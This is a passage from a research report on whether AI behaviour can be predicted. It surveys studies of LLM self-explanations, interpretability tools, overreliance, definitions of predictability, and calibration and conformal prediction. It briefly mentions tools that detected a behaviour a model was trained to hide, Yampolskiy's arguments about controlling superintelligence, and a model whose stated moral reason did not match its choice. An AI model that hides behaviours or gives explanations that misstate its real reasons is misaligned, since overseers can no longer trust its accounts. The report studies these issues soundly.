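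Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether explanations written by GPT-4 helped 28 people predict the model's answers. Each participant saw a yes/no question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up, first without the explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

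The participants' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that participants could apply to the follow-up question, such as whether a national programme of free school lunches exists. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's average accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people had also answered, a model judge agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. These results cast doubt on the now common practice of using a language model in place of a human observer, since an explanation that helps a language model predict another model may help a person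 very little.

### Models in place of human observers

Researchers use models as observers because they can make thousands of predictions for little money, but these observers need careful instructions. For example, the prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a warning that the model being predicted makes mistakes, so always predicting the correct answer will not work.

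Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the broadest of these tests, with 18 language models and five model observers. The models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. The follow-up cases came from the same data sets and differed from the original in at most two features, so they were realistic. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation achieved:

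normalized simulatability gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A is the observers' accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped in predicting the models' behavior, with gains between 11% and 37%. The gains varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. In plain accuracy, the improvement was 4 to 11 points.

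In about 5–15% of cases, an explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

An explanation might help because it offers a sensible reason for the answer, whether or not the model used that reason. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The gain for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the replacements kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. They take the remainder as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but most of the gain doesn't depend on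 such knowledge. The replacements could still be accurate, though, if different models tend to give the same answer for the same reasons.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on the same task. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and an observer, also a model, predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Hong and Roth turned attributions into sentences, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence of the passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

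| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten more fluently | 2.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 |

Fluent rewriting did not make up for missing context. Llama's chain of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama's behavior, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other two models'. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the task that applied to any of the models.

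### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary use

The questions in these studies have a fixed format and a short list of possible answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one example, a short piece of code contained a function with parameters named "max" and "min", although it could return values above "max". Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the code in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

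An automated investigator ran thousands of such experiments. A model observer, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the frequency by at most 15.

Some observers could also use a tool that reads the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Observers did no better with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same with observers from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for the tools.

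In earlier contests, all three tools had helped investigators find a behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide. In the new test, the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, so the test matters only as a measure of what the tools reveal. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that tools that succeed with planted behaviours will also succeed with natural ones.

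Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their experiments, the models became substantially better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, even with new kinds of prompt. Training them to write open-ended explanations produced weaker, mixed results. The researchers also cite a warning from Hase and Potts, whose training method gained 35 points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

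### Changing the network instead of the input

An engineer may want to foresee the effects of altering the network itself. Kimura and Tanaka (2020), in *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, propose including this ability in the definition of interpretability. They define a model's human predictability as how easily a person can predict how perturbing the model will change its output.

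Kimura and Tanaka illustrate the idea with two ways of writing a curve. A polynomial adds up powers of x, such as a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³. A Fourier series adds up waves of different frequencies, such as b₁ sin πx + b₂ sin 2πx. Raising b₂ strengthens one wave without changing the others, which is easy to picture. They consider the polynomial less interpretable because its terms overlap, so changing one coefficient affects aspects of the curve that other terms also control. The polynomial looks simpler on paper, so by this definition a simple formula isn't necessarily interpretable. But the contrast is less sharp than they suggest, since adding 0.1 to a₂ always adds exactly 0.1x² to the output.

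Kimura and Tanaka also built a network that recognises 40 attributes of faces, such as smiling or black hair, and shows which internal channels it uses for each. Users can then look for channels with similar roles and remove the duplicates. Kimura and Tanaka measured how accuracy changed as they removed channels, and found that their method chose which channels to remove better than random selection did. Testing whether people can foresee such changes would need an experiment like Hase and Bansal's, but with altered networks instead of altered inputs.

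### Feeling able to predict

Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire to measure this feeling properly. It covers three aspects:

- Epistemic predictability is the feeling of having seen enough of the system's behaviour to know what it will do.
- Aleatory predictability is the feeling that the system behaves consistently and not at random.
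- Effective predictability is the overall feeling of being able to tell what will come next.

The researchers asked 40 people what understanding or predicting an AI system meant to them and wrote 60 candidate statements. Six experts reviewed the statements, and 25 people then rated the remaining ones and explained their ratings. Next, 200 people rated 12 statements after watching one of five invented systems sort coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers kept six statements, two for each aspect, including "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." Respondents rate each from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

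Responses to the statements were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.96). The scores also differed between the invented systems, as they should, although only six of the ten pairs differed significantly. The theory distinguishes three aspects, but these respondents' scores for them correlated at about 0.9, so the questionnaire in effect measures a single feeling.

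Another 200 people then studied 20 outputs of a program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. They used what they had learned to predict its outputs for new sentences. The program added up scores for individual words, so explanations that showed those scores were faithful by design. Some participants saw the word scores as a heat map, some as a bar chart and some not at all. Two other groups saw no explanations and used versions of the program with random noise.

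People's sense that they could predict the system had almost no correlation with how well they predicted it (r = 0.05, p = 0.48). In a more flexible statistical model, which allowed for curved relationships and controlled for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the system did so moderately better, while those who trusted it more predicted worse. The link between feeling able to predict and predicting well is fragile, because it appears only after adjusting for other questionnaires, one of which correlates strongly with the one measuring that feeling (r = 0.86).

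Heat maps made people feel better able to predict the program's output than bar charts did, though both contained the same information and neither improved their predictions. Noise made their predictions worse but didn't lower how able they felt to predict. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the program. People couldn't do this with the invented shapes, which were unfamiliar. To find out whether its radiologists understand a network, a hospital therefore has to test their predictions rather than ask them.

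### Overreliance on wrong answers

People over-rely on a system when they accept a wrong output they should have rejected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested for this using a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. They measured how much people's estimates differed from the model's.

The table shows whether seeing the formula made people stay closer to the wrong price. The effect sizes are in standard deviations and are calculated from the reported test statistics.

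| Experiment | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | Closer to the wrong price, by about 0.2 |
| 2: Typical American prices | Closer to the wrong price, by about 0.3 |
| 3: People first made their own estimate | No detectable effect |
| 4: No warning | Closer to the wrong price, by about 0.4 |
| 4: Warning that the apartment was unusual | No detectable effect |

The researchers mainly attribute the effect to information overload. People who are busy reading a formula may not notice that the apartment is odd, and a warning restores their attention. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the short formula guessed the model's inflated price more accurately, and that number may have pulled their own estimate upwards. If so, being able to foresee the model's output made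 its mistake harder to correct. The guessing step can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left that step out.

A hidden formula did not protect people either. In the first experiment, all four groups with a model gave higher estimates for this apartment than the group without one. On ordinary apartments the model helped, and people would have done better still by following it exactly. Showing the short formula did not make them follow it more closely than a hidden eight-fact model. The third experiment confirmed this with a measure called weight of advice:

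weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way toward the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.25. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Other trials have had mixed results. Schuff and colleagues cite work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong outputs, and a study of stock prices in which explanations helped people judge whether a prediction was right. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Haag that found no significant difference between types of explanation in how well people performed with AI support.

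Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers flag unusual cases, hide a model's workings until the user asks for them, and have users commit to their own estimate before they see the model's. With the X-ray network, a radiologist would record a diagnosis before opening the heat map. The evidence for this order comes from a study in which members of the public estimated apartment prices, so a hospital would need to test it with its own radiologists, on cases that include some of the network's known mistakes.

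## What does it mean to say that a network is predictable?

The people in these experiments tried to predict a network's output for one new case, usually with the help of an explanation. A hospital manager who asks whether the X-ray network is predictable may instead want a forecast of how many diagnoses it will get wrong next year. The question has a definite answer only if the manager specifies who should be able to predict what, from what information, and how far ahead.

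| Claim about the X-ray network | What | By whom | From what | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This X-ray will score 0.83" | Output | Anyone with a copy of the network | The image | Seconds |
| "The network will be wrong about this patient" | Success | A separate program | The patient's age and the sharpness of the image | Before the network runs |
| "It will be wrong about 10 patients in 100" | Error rate | A hospital statistician | Last year's results | A year |
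| "The next version will be more accurate" | Success of a future network | The supplier | The size and training data of earlier versions | Before training |

### Repeatable output

Engineers often call a system predictable if it gives the same output every time it receives the same input. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and does nothing it should not. One, who worked on insurance decisions, named repeatability and data security as the two key requirements. An interviewee also wanted small changes in the input to cause only small changes in the output. This is a separate requirement, since a network can give an X-ray the same score every time but give a nearly identical one a very different score.

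Language models rarely produce repeatable text, because of random sampling and rounding. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that strict repeatability would even be harmful in a system that judges moral questions, where values conflict and answers need nuance. It proposes "broad predictability", which allows outputs to vary as long as they stay in line with moral norms. Under this definition, it is enough to predict that an output will be acceptable, without predicting exactly what it will be.

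A system's behavior can be repeatable without being foreseeable. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even "frozen" systems, which have stopped learning, are unpredictable on kinds of input that were rare in their training data. Some frozen systems also keep an internal state from earlier inputs, so the same input can give different results without randomness.

### Foreseeable output

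An observer can foresee an output if they can work it out before the system produces it. Wolfram notes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that even someone who knows all of a system's rules may have no quicker way to find the result than to run the system.

Yampolskiy uses a demanding version of this sense. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the definition, under which an intelligent system is unpredictable if people cannot precisely and consistently predict its specific actions, even when they know its goals. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) points out that the developers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make each turn.

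Yampolskiy also offers a proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves. They would then be as smart as the system, contradicting the definition. At most, the proof applies to predictions of exact decisions by unaided human thought. An engineer could predict a deterministic system's decisions by running a second copy, without becoming any smarter. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting results. A weak chess player can't name a strong program's next move but can be nearly certain that the program will win. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance.

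*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines two degrees of predictability, the weaker of which does not require an exact forecast. An AI is weakly predictable in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Suppose a hospital's AI can admit a patient, order more tests or send the patient home. If the hospital can rule out only that the AI will send a patient with pneumonia home, the AI is weakly predictable, but that may be enough for the hospital.

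### Foreseeable success and matching confidence

Users often care more about whether a system's output will be good than about what the output will be. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) therefore separates predictability from reliability and notes that a failure can be predictable. For example, a network that always misreads X-rays of patients with pacemakers is unreliable for those patients, but a doctor who knows about the fault can foresee each mistake.

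People may also call a network predictable when its stated confidence matches its rate of success, a property known as calibration. For example, about 90% of the diagnoses that a calibrated network gives with 90% confidence are correct, so its confidence is a good guide to how many will be correct. But if a network gives every diagnosis with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its confidence does not show which patients it will misdiagnose.

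The three invented systems in the table show that a system can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another. The first is the program from the start of the report that always answers "no pneumonia", in a hospital where 10% of patients have it.

| System | Repeatable output | Foreseeable output | Foreseeable success | Confidence matches success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no pneumonia", with 90% confidence | Yes | Yes, by anyone | Only by someone who can diagnose pneumonia | Yes |
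| X-ray network that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident | Yes | By running a copy | Depends on the forecaster | No |
| Chatbot that words each answer differently but always adds correctly, with 100% confidence | No | The sum but not the wording | Yes, by anyone | Yes |

Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire measures people's feeling that they can predict a system, which is different from all of these.

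### The international standard

ISO/IEC 22989 defines predictability as the property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 notes that the wording comes from a 2019 report on privacy, where the assumptions were about personal data and how a system processes it. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard as a European one, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, which national bodies had to adopt by December 2023.

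The definition specifies who makes the prediction (stakeholders) and what they predict (the output), but not what information they have or how far ahead they look. It clearly covers repeatable and foreseeable output, since "this X-ray will get the same score tomorrow" and "this X-ray will score above 0.8" are assumptions about the output. It covers foreseeable success only if being correct counts as a fact about the output. It covers matching confidence if the network outputs its confidence along with the diagnosis. It doesn't cover what happens to the patient afterwards, because that isn't part of the output.

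The standard also doesn't specify how to measure predictability or how often an assumption must hold to count as reliable, so a hospital could not use it to decide which of two networks is more predictable.

### The Predictable AI formula

*Predictable artificial intelligence*, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, defines predictability as the extent to which key "validity indicators" can be anticipated. These are measurable outcomes such as correctness, safety, fairness, energy use or response time. The paper was posted in 2023, and a journal published a revised version in January 2026.

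They focus on outcomes rather than behaviour because predicting full behaviour is often impossible and may be pointless. A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't need to know every turn of the wheel in advance, only whether the car will arrive safely. Someone who asks a language model for a wedding invitation wants good text that they could not have predicted.

In the simple case of one task, one system and one user at a time, they define unpredictability Q as

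Q(p, D, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

- i is the instance, a single task such as one X-ray or one car journey.
- s is the system, and u is the user.
- D, which they call the ecosystem, describes how often each combination of instance, system and user occurs.
- V is the validity indicator, and v is the value it turns out to have, for example 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong.
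- p gives the true probability of each value of V for a particular instance, system and user.
- p̂ is a predictor, which estimates that probability. The vertical bar means "given".
- F_b is the family of predictors available within a budget b, which may limit their data, computing time or complexity.
- S is the score that measures how bad a forecast was, such as the Brier score, (p̂ − v)².
- E is the average over the cases in D and over the chance outcomes in p.

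Q is the lowest average score of any predictor in the family. It is therefore the forecasting error of the best predictor the budget allows, and a lower Q means a more predictable system.

The definition can be narrow or broad, depending on the question. Zhou and colleagues suggest fixing the system as GPT-5 and the user as Alice, so that Q measures how hard it is to predict whether GPT-5 will answer her requests well. Q might be higher for a user who asks stranger questions. A more general version involves predicting V at time t + h from the history up to time t, where h is how far ahead the prediction is. For a fleet of cars, this could mean using the results of a car's last five trips to predict the result of its next one.

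The formula doesn't specify who or what the predictor is. Zhou and colleagues consider people, the system itself (through its stated confidence) and a separate model called an assessor. Most of their predictors make a forecast before the system runs, but some judge its output afterwards, as a content filter does. Seeing the output makes prediction easier, but it requires running the system first and may come too late if the system acts on the world directly.

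### The best forecast for a 0.7 chance

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a forecaster gives it a probability f. The expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f² = (f − 0.7)² + 0.21

The expected score is lowest when f = 0.7. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, and a forecast of 1 has 0.30. A forecaster who knows the true probability therefore does best by stating it. Scores with this property are called proper, and Zhou and colleagues require S to be proper.

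Even the perfect forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, because nobody can know a random outcome in advance. Zhou and colleagues call this part aleatoric uncertainty. The other part, (f − 0.7)², is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from the forecaster's ignorance and can shrink with more information or a better method. If the X-ray network's errors were random, with a 70% chance of being right about every patient, a hospital could never bring its expected score below 0.21. A fixed network's errors are not random in this way, so a hospital with more information about each patient may be able to score lower.

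### Six cars with the same average

Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems that operate on roads that vary in fog and number of bends. All six have an expected validity of 62.5%, which means roughly that each succeeds on 62.5% of its journeys, but they differ in where they fail.

| System | What a simple forecast of success needs |
|---|---|
| A | How winding the road is |
| B | How foggy it is |
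| C and D | Both |
| E and F | More than a simple formula with these two features |

Here the predictors are logistic formulas, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability between 0 and 1, and the budget b is the number of features they may use. With b = 1, for example, a predictor for system A could be

p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁ × windingness)))

where training sets the weights w₀ and w₁. A passenger who knows only the average would forecast 0.625 for every journey and have an expected Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. If system A succeeded on every road with fewer than a certain number of bends and failed on all others, a formula that used windingness could bring the score close to 0. Systems C and D need b = 2. For E and F, even two features don't make a simple formula much use.

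A test that reported only average success would rate all six systems the same. But a passenger could avoid system A's failures by choosing straighter roads, and would have no similar way to avoid E's or F's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is better.

The failures of E and F may still follow a pattern that a more complicated predictor could find. If the outcomes are not random and the family includes every computable function, Q can approach zero with enough data and computing time. Zhou and colleagues add that finding a perfect predictor would usually be intractable.

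### Perfectly predictable failure

A car that always arrives has an unpredictability of zero, but so does a car that never arrives, because a forecaster can give every journey a success probability of 0 and always be right. The measure therefore doesn't reflect quality, and Zhou and colleagues want developers to balance low unpredictability against high expected validity. In a competition where AI agents had to find their way to rewards in a virtual world, the agent Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru could be the better choice.

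Even a simple, perfectly explainable system can be hard to predict in this sense. In another of their examples, a program sends customer complaints to one of five departments. One version sends every complaint to department 4, which is right for 15% of them. Its output is trivial to foresee and explain. But to foresee when it will be right, a forecaster has to recognise the complaints that belong in department 4, which is part of the job the program should have done.

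Zhou and colleagues give this program a predictability of 0.70, and give 0.20 to a program that picks departments at random. They define predictability as the chance that the best predictor correctly says whether the answer will be right. These figures don't fit that definition, because someone who always predicted that the answer would be wrong would be correct 85% of the time for the first program and 80% of the time for the second. Zhou and colleagues' broader point about randomness still holds in a different form. Nobody can do better than 80% with the random program, because chance decides which of its answers are right, but a forecaster who reads the complaints may do better than 85% with the first program.

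### The validity envelope

A system that fails in some conditions can still be useful if its users know which conditions to avoid. Zhou and colleagues use the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which users can foresee that the system will succeed. For system A, the envelope would be the straighter roads, and the operator would refuse journeys on the others.

Formally, the envelope is the largest part of the ecosystem over which the expected validity is at least ω and the average forecasting score is at most σ. An operator who chose ω = 0.9 and σ = 0.05 would want the car to succeed on at least 90% of accepted journeys and the forecasts for those journeys to have an average Brier score of at most 0.05.

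The formal definition doesn't quite match the idea, because both requirements concern averages. Suppose a car always succeeds on 90 of 100 journeys and always fails on the other 10, which are in thick fog. A forecaster who knows about the fog predicts all 100 results perfectly, so the average score is 0, and the average success is exactly 0.9. The full set of 100 journeys therefore meets both requirements. Since the envelope is the largest set that does so, it includes the 10 journeys certain to fail.

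Zhou and colleagues also describe a rule that avoids this problem. The operator accepts a journey only if that journey's own predicted probability of success is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the operator would refuse all ten journeys in the fog. The rule works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate, including in unusual conditions.

### The choice of predictor

Because Q depends on the family of predictors, a network does not have a single degree of predictability. An X-ray network might be unpredictable to radiologists but predictable to a program trained on thousands of the network's past mistakes. Zhou and colleagues accept this in their preprint *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), noting that some phenomena look unpredictable until someone finds a new method.

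Adding predictors to the family can lower Q but never raise it, since the old best predictor is still available. In practice, researchers train one predictor and measure its errors. Low error is evidence that the system is predictable, but high error may only be due to a poor choice of predictor. *PredictaBoard* (2025), which applies the formula to language models, therefore tests each model together with a particular assessor.

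This dependence helps resolve a disagreement over whether AI systems are inherently unpredictable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, discusses what Taddeo and colleagues call the "predictability problem", the difficulty of anticipating how AI systems will behave in use even when they work as designed. It suggests that language models may be inherently unpredictable, but that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Both can be true under Zhou and colleagues' definition, because evaluation reduces the error that comes from ignorance but not the error that comes from random sampling.

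The choice of predictor could also matter in court. Zhou and colleagues note that liability depends on whether a risk was foreseeable, and argue that the test should be whether anyone could have foreseen the harm using any diligent method that was available and conceivable. If the X-ray network missed a patient's pneumonia, the hospital might show that its radiologists could not have predicted the mistake, but the patient's lawyer could reply that an assessor that takes little compute would have flagged the case.

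### The choice of outcome

Whoever uses the formula must also choose which outcomes to predict. If V records only whether the X-ray network answers within one second, Q may be almost zero, but this doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis. Recording only whether the diagnosis is right would count a missed pneumonia the same as a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that V can combine all the benefits and harms people care about, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed pneumonia.

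Q can also be low for a network that occasionally does serious harm. Suppose the network seriously harms one patient in 1,000 and nobody can tell which one. A forecaster who gives every patient a 0.001 chance of harm has an expected Brier score of about 0.001, far better than the 0.21 for the event with a probability of 0.7. The score is low because the harm is rare, but the forecast does nothing to protect the patient who will be harmed. Q is therefore most useful for comparing systems with the same rate of success, such as the six cars.

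How much predictability is enough depends on how the system is used. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) asks what level is appropriate for an AI weapon "in any given instance of use". This implies that a single threshold may not suit every situation.

### Unpredictable but not unprestatable

All these definitions assume that someone can list the possible outcomes before estimating how likely each is. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, call a process "unprestatable" when this is impossible because nobody can foresee how the set of possibilities will change. A die roll is unpredictable but prestatable, since nobody knows which number will come up but everyone knows the six possibilities.

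Their main example of an unprestatable process is the evolution of life. Part of the reasoning appears in *Emergence of Organisms*, which discusses an engine block used as the chassis of a tractor. The block could also be used as a paperweight or to crack open a coconut, and nobody could deduce one of these uses from another. In evolution, a body part can similarly acquire a function that nobody could have listed beforehand. *The World Is Not a Theorem* calls such possible uses affordances, the psychologist Gibson's term for the actions that an object makes possible for an animal.

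Roli and colleagues argue that today's AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but still prestatable, meaning that their possible behaviors can be listed in advance, and that they therefore lack the most inventive kind of creativity. The claim that they are prestatable is easy to defend if it concerns outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10^5,000 different texts of 1,000 tokens. These are far too many to print, but a simple program could in principle list them all before the model runs.

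But the same is true of human writing. Every novel is one of a finite number of possible letter sequences of a given length, and nobody takes this as proof that novelists cannot invent anything. If the claim is about what texts mean or what people can do with them, listing the possible sequences does not settle it for machines either.

In an earlier paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that because nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, algorithms cannot deal with them, and only organisms can exploit new ones. This inference is doubtful because a program doesn't need a complete list of uses to find a new one, just as a person can crack a coconut on an engine block without such a list.

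The preprint *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rounding errors, which make a model's output vary between runs in ways nobody can repeat, might be a basis for genuinely new behaviour. But rounding errors only affect which of the possible texts a model produces, so they make its output harder to predict, while the possible outputs could still be stated in advance.

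The more serious difficulty in measuring predictability is that people may use a network's output in ways its developers never imagined. The X-ray network can output only a score between 0 and 1, but doctors, insurers and patients may all find unexpected uses for it. An insurer might use it to set premiums, for example. Researchers have to define a validity indicator before they can forecast it, so a low Q doesn't rule out kinds of harm that nobody has thought to include.

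## How well can success and failure be predicted case by case?

To decide which of a neural network's X-ray diagnoses to double-check, a hospital needs a forecast of whether each one is correct. The forecast can come from the network's own confidence score, from an assessor (a separate program trained on the network's past results), or from a radiologist who judges from experience which images the network will get wrong. Researchers score all three kinds of forecast with the same few measures.

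### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with the share of right answers. A tester sorts the cases into bands by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

where n is the total number of cases, n_b is the number in band b, p̄_b is their average confidence and ȳ_b is the share that were right. Zero is perfect.

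The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), called AUC in the pneumonia studies, measures discrimination. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

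Suppose the developers offer two versions of the X-ray network, each correct for 90 of 100 patients. Version 1 gives every diagnosis a confidence of 0.9. Version 2 gives a confidence of 1.0 to 80 diagnoses, all correct, and 0.5 to the other 20, of which 10 are correct.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Version 2 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The 0.94 comes from pairing each of Version 2's 90 right answers with each of its 10 wrong ones, which makes 900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs, and both answers have a confidence of 0.5 in the other 100. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (800 + 50)/900.

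Both versions are perfectly calibrated, but only Version 2 helps a doctor choose which cases to check. A doctor who reviews its 20 uncertain diagnoses will see all ten mistakes. With Version 1, the doctor has to pick 20 diagnoses at random and will see two mistakes on average. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, reports AUROC beside the other two measures.

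ECE also depends on how the tester sets the confidence bands. A third version might give a confidence of 0.8 to 50 diagnoses, all of them right, and 1.0 to another 50, of which 40 are right. With ten equal bands between 0 and 1, its ECE is 0.2. With five, all 100 diagnoses fall into one band, where the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 0.9, so the ECE is 0. Yet this version gives higher confidence to its mistakes than to most of its right answers, and its AUROC is only 0.22.

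The Brier score can be calculated without grouping forecasts into bands, but interpreting it requires a baseline. Someone who knows only a system's overall success rate r, and forecasts r for every case, scores r(1 − r). That is 0.09 for a system that is right 90% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right half the time. A score of 0.09 is therefore no better than the baseline for the first system, but much better than the baseline for the second.

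Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a network's diagnoses are right 83% of the time when it reports 98% confidence, the hospital can read 98% as 83%. Relabelling can't improve Version 1's discrimination, because every patient has the same number.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes other cases to a person. With a threshold of 0.95, Version 2 would diagnose 80 patients without a mistake and refer 20 to a doctor, while Version 1 would refer everybody. With a threshold of 0.9 or lower, Version 1 would diagnose everybody and make all ten mistakes.

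An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate a system would be on the remaining cases for each share of cases it could reject. Version 2's curve starts at 90% accuracy and reaches 100% once the system rejects a fifth of the cases, while Version 1's stays at 90%.

Discrimination determines the shape of this curve, but calibration matters when the hospital chooses a threshold. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a second look, the hospital should refer every patient whose chance of a right diagnosis is below 0.9. It can apply that rule directly to the stated probabilities only if diagnoses given a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

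### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the hospital a set of diagnoses instead of just one. The set contains the right diagnosis with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α, even when the network's confidence is badly calibrated.

In the simplest form, the hospital takes n X-rays with confirmed diagnoses that played no part in training, called the calibration data. For each one it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the network did badly. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a cut-off q. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be at most q. The guarantee is

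P(the set contains the right diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration X-rays and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. Suppose it is 0.75. If the network gives a new patient a 0.9 probability of pneumonia, "pneumonia" scores 0.1 and "no pneumonia" scores 0.9, so the set contains only "pneumonia". If the probability is 0.7, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, so the set contains both diagnoses and a doctor has to decide.

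The proof assumes that the new X-ray is exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the 100 X-rays is equally likely. The new X-ray's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90 with a probability of 0.9 (ties can only raise this). The argument holds even for a poor network, but a poor network produces more sets that contain both diagnoses.

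X-rays from a different hospital or a new machine may break the assumption, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the guarantee holds, it is only an average over patients. If nine in ten patients are adults, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of adults and only 45% of children and still meet the 90% target.

Even when the guarantee holds, sets with a single diagnosis may be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose 40 of 100 patients get both diagnoses. Those sets can't be wrong, so all ten permitted mistakes may fall among the other 60 patients, whose single diagnoses would then be right only 83% of the time. A doctor who acts on single diagnoses needs to measure their accuracy separately.

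### Language models' confidence in their answers

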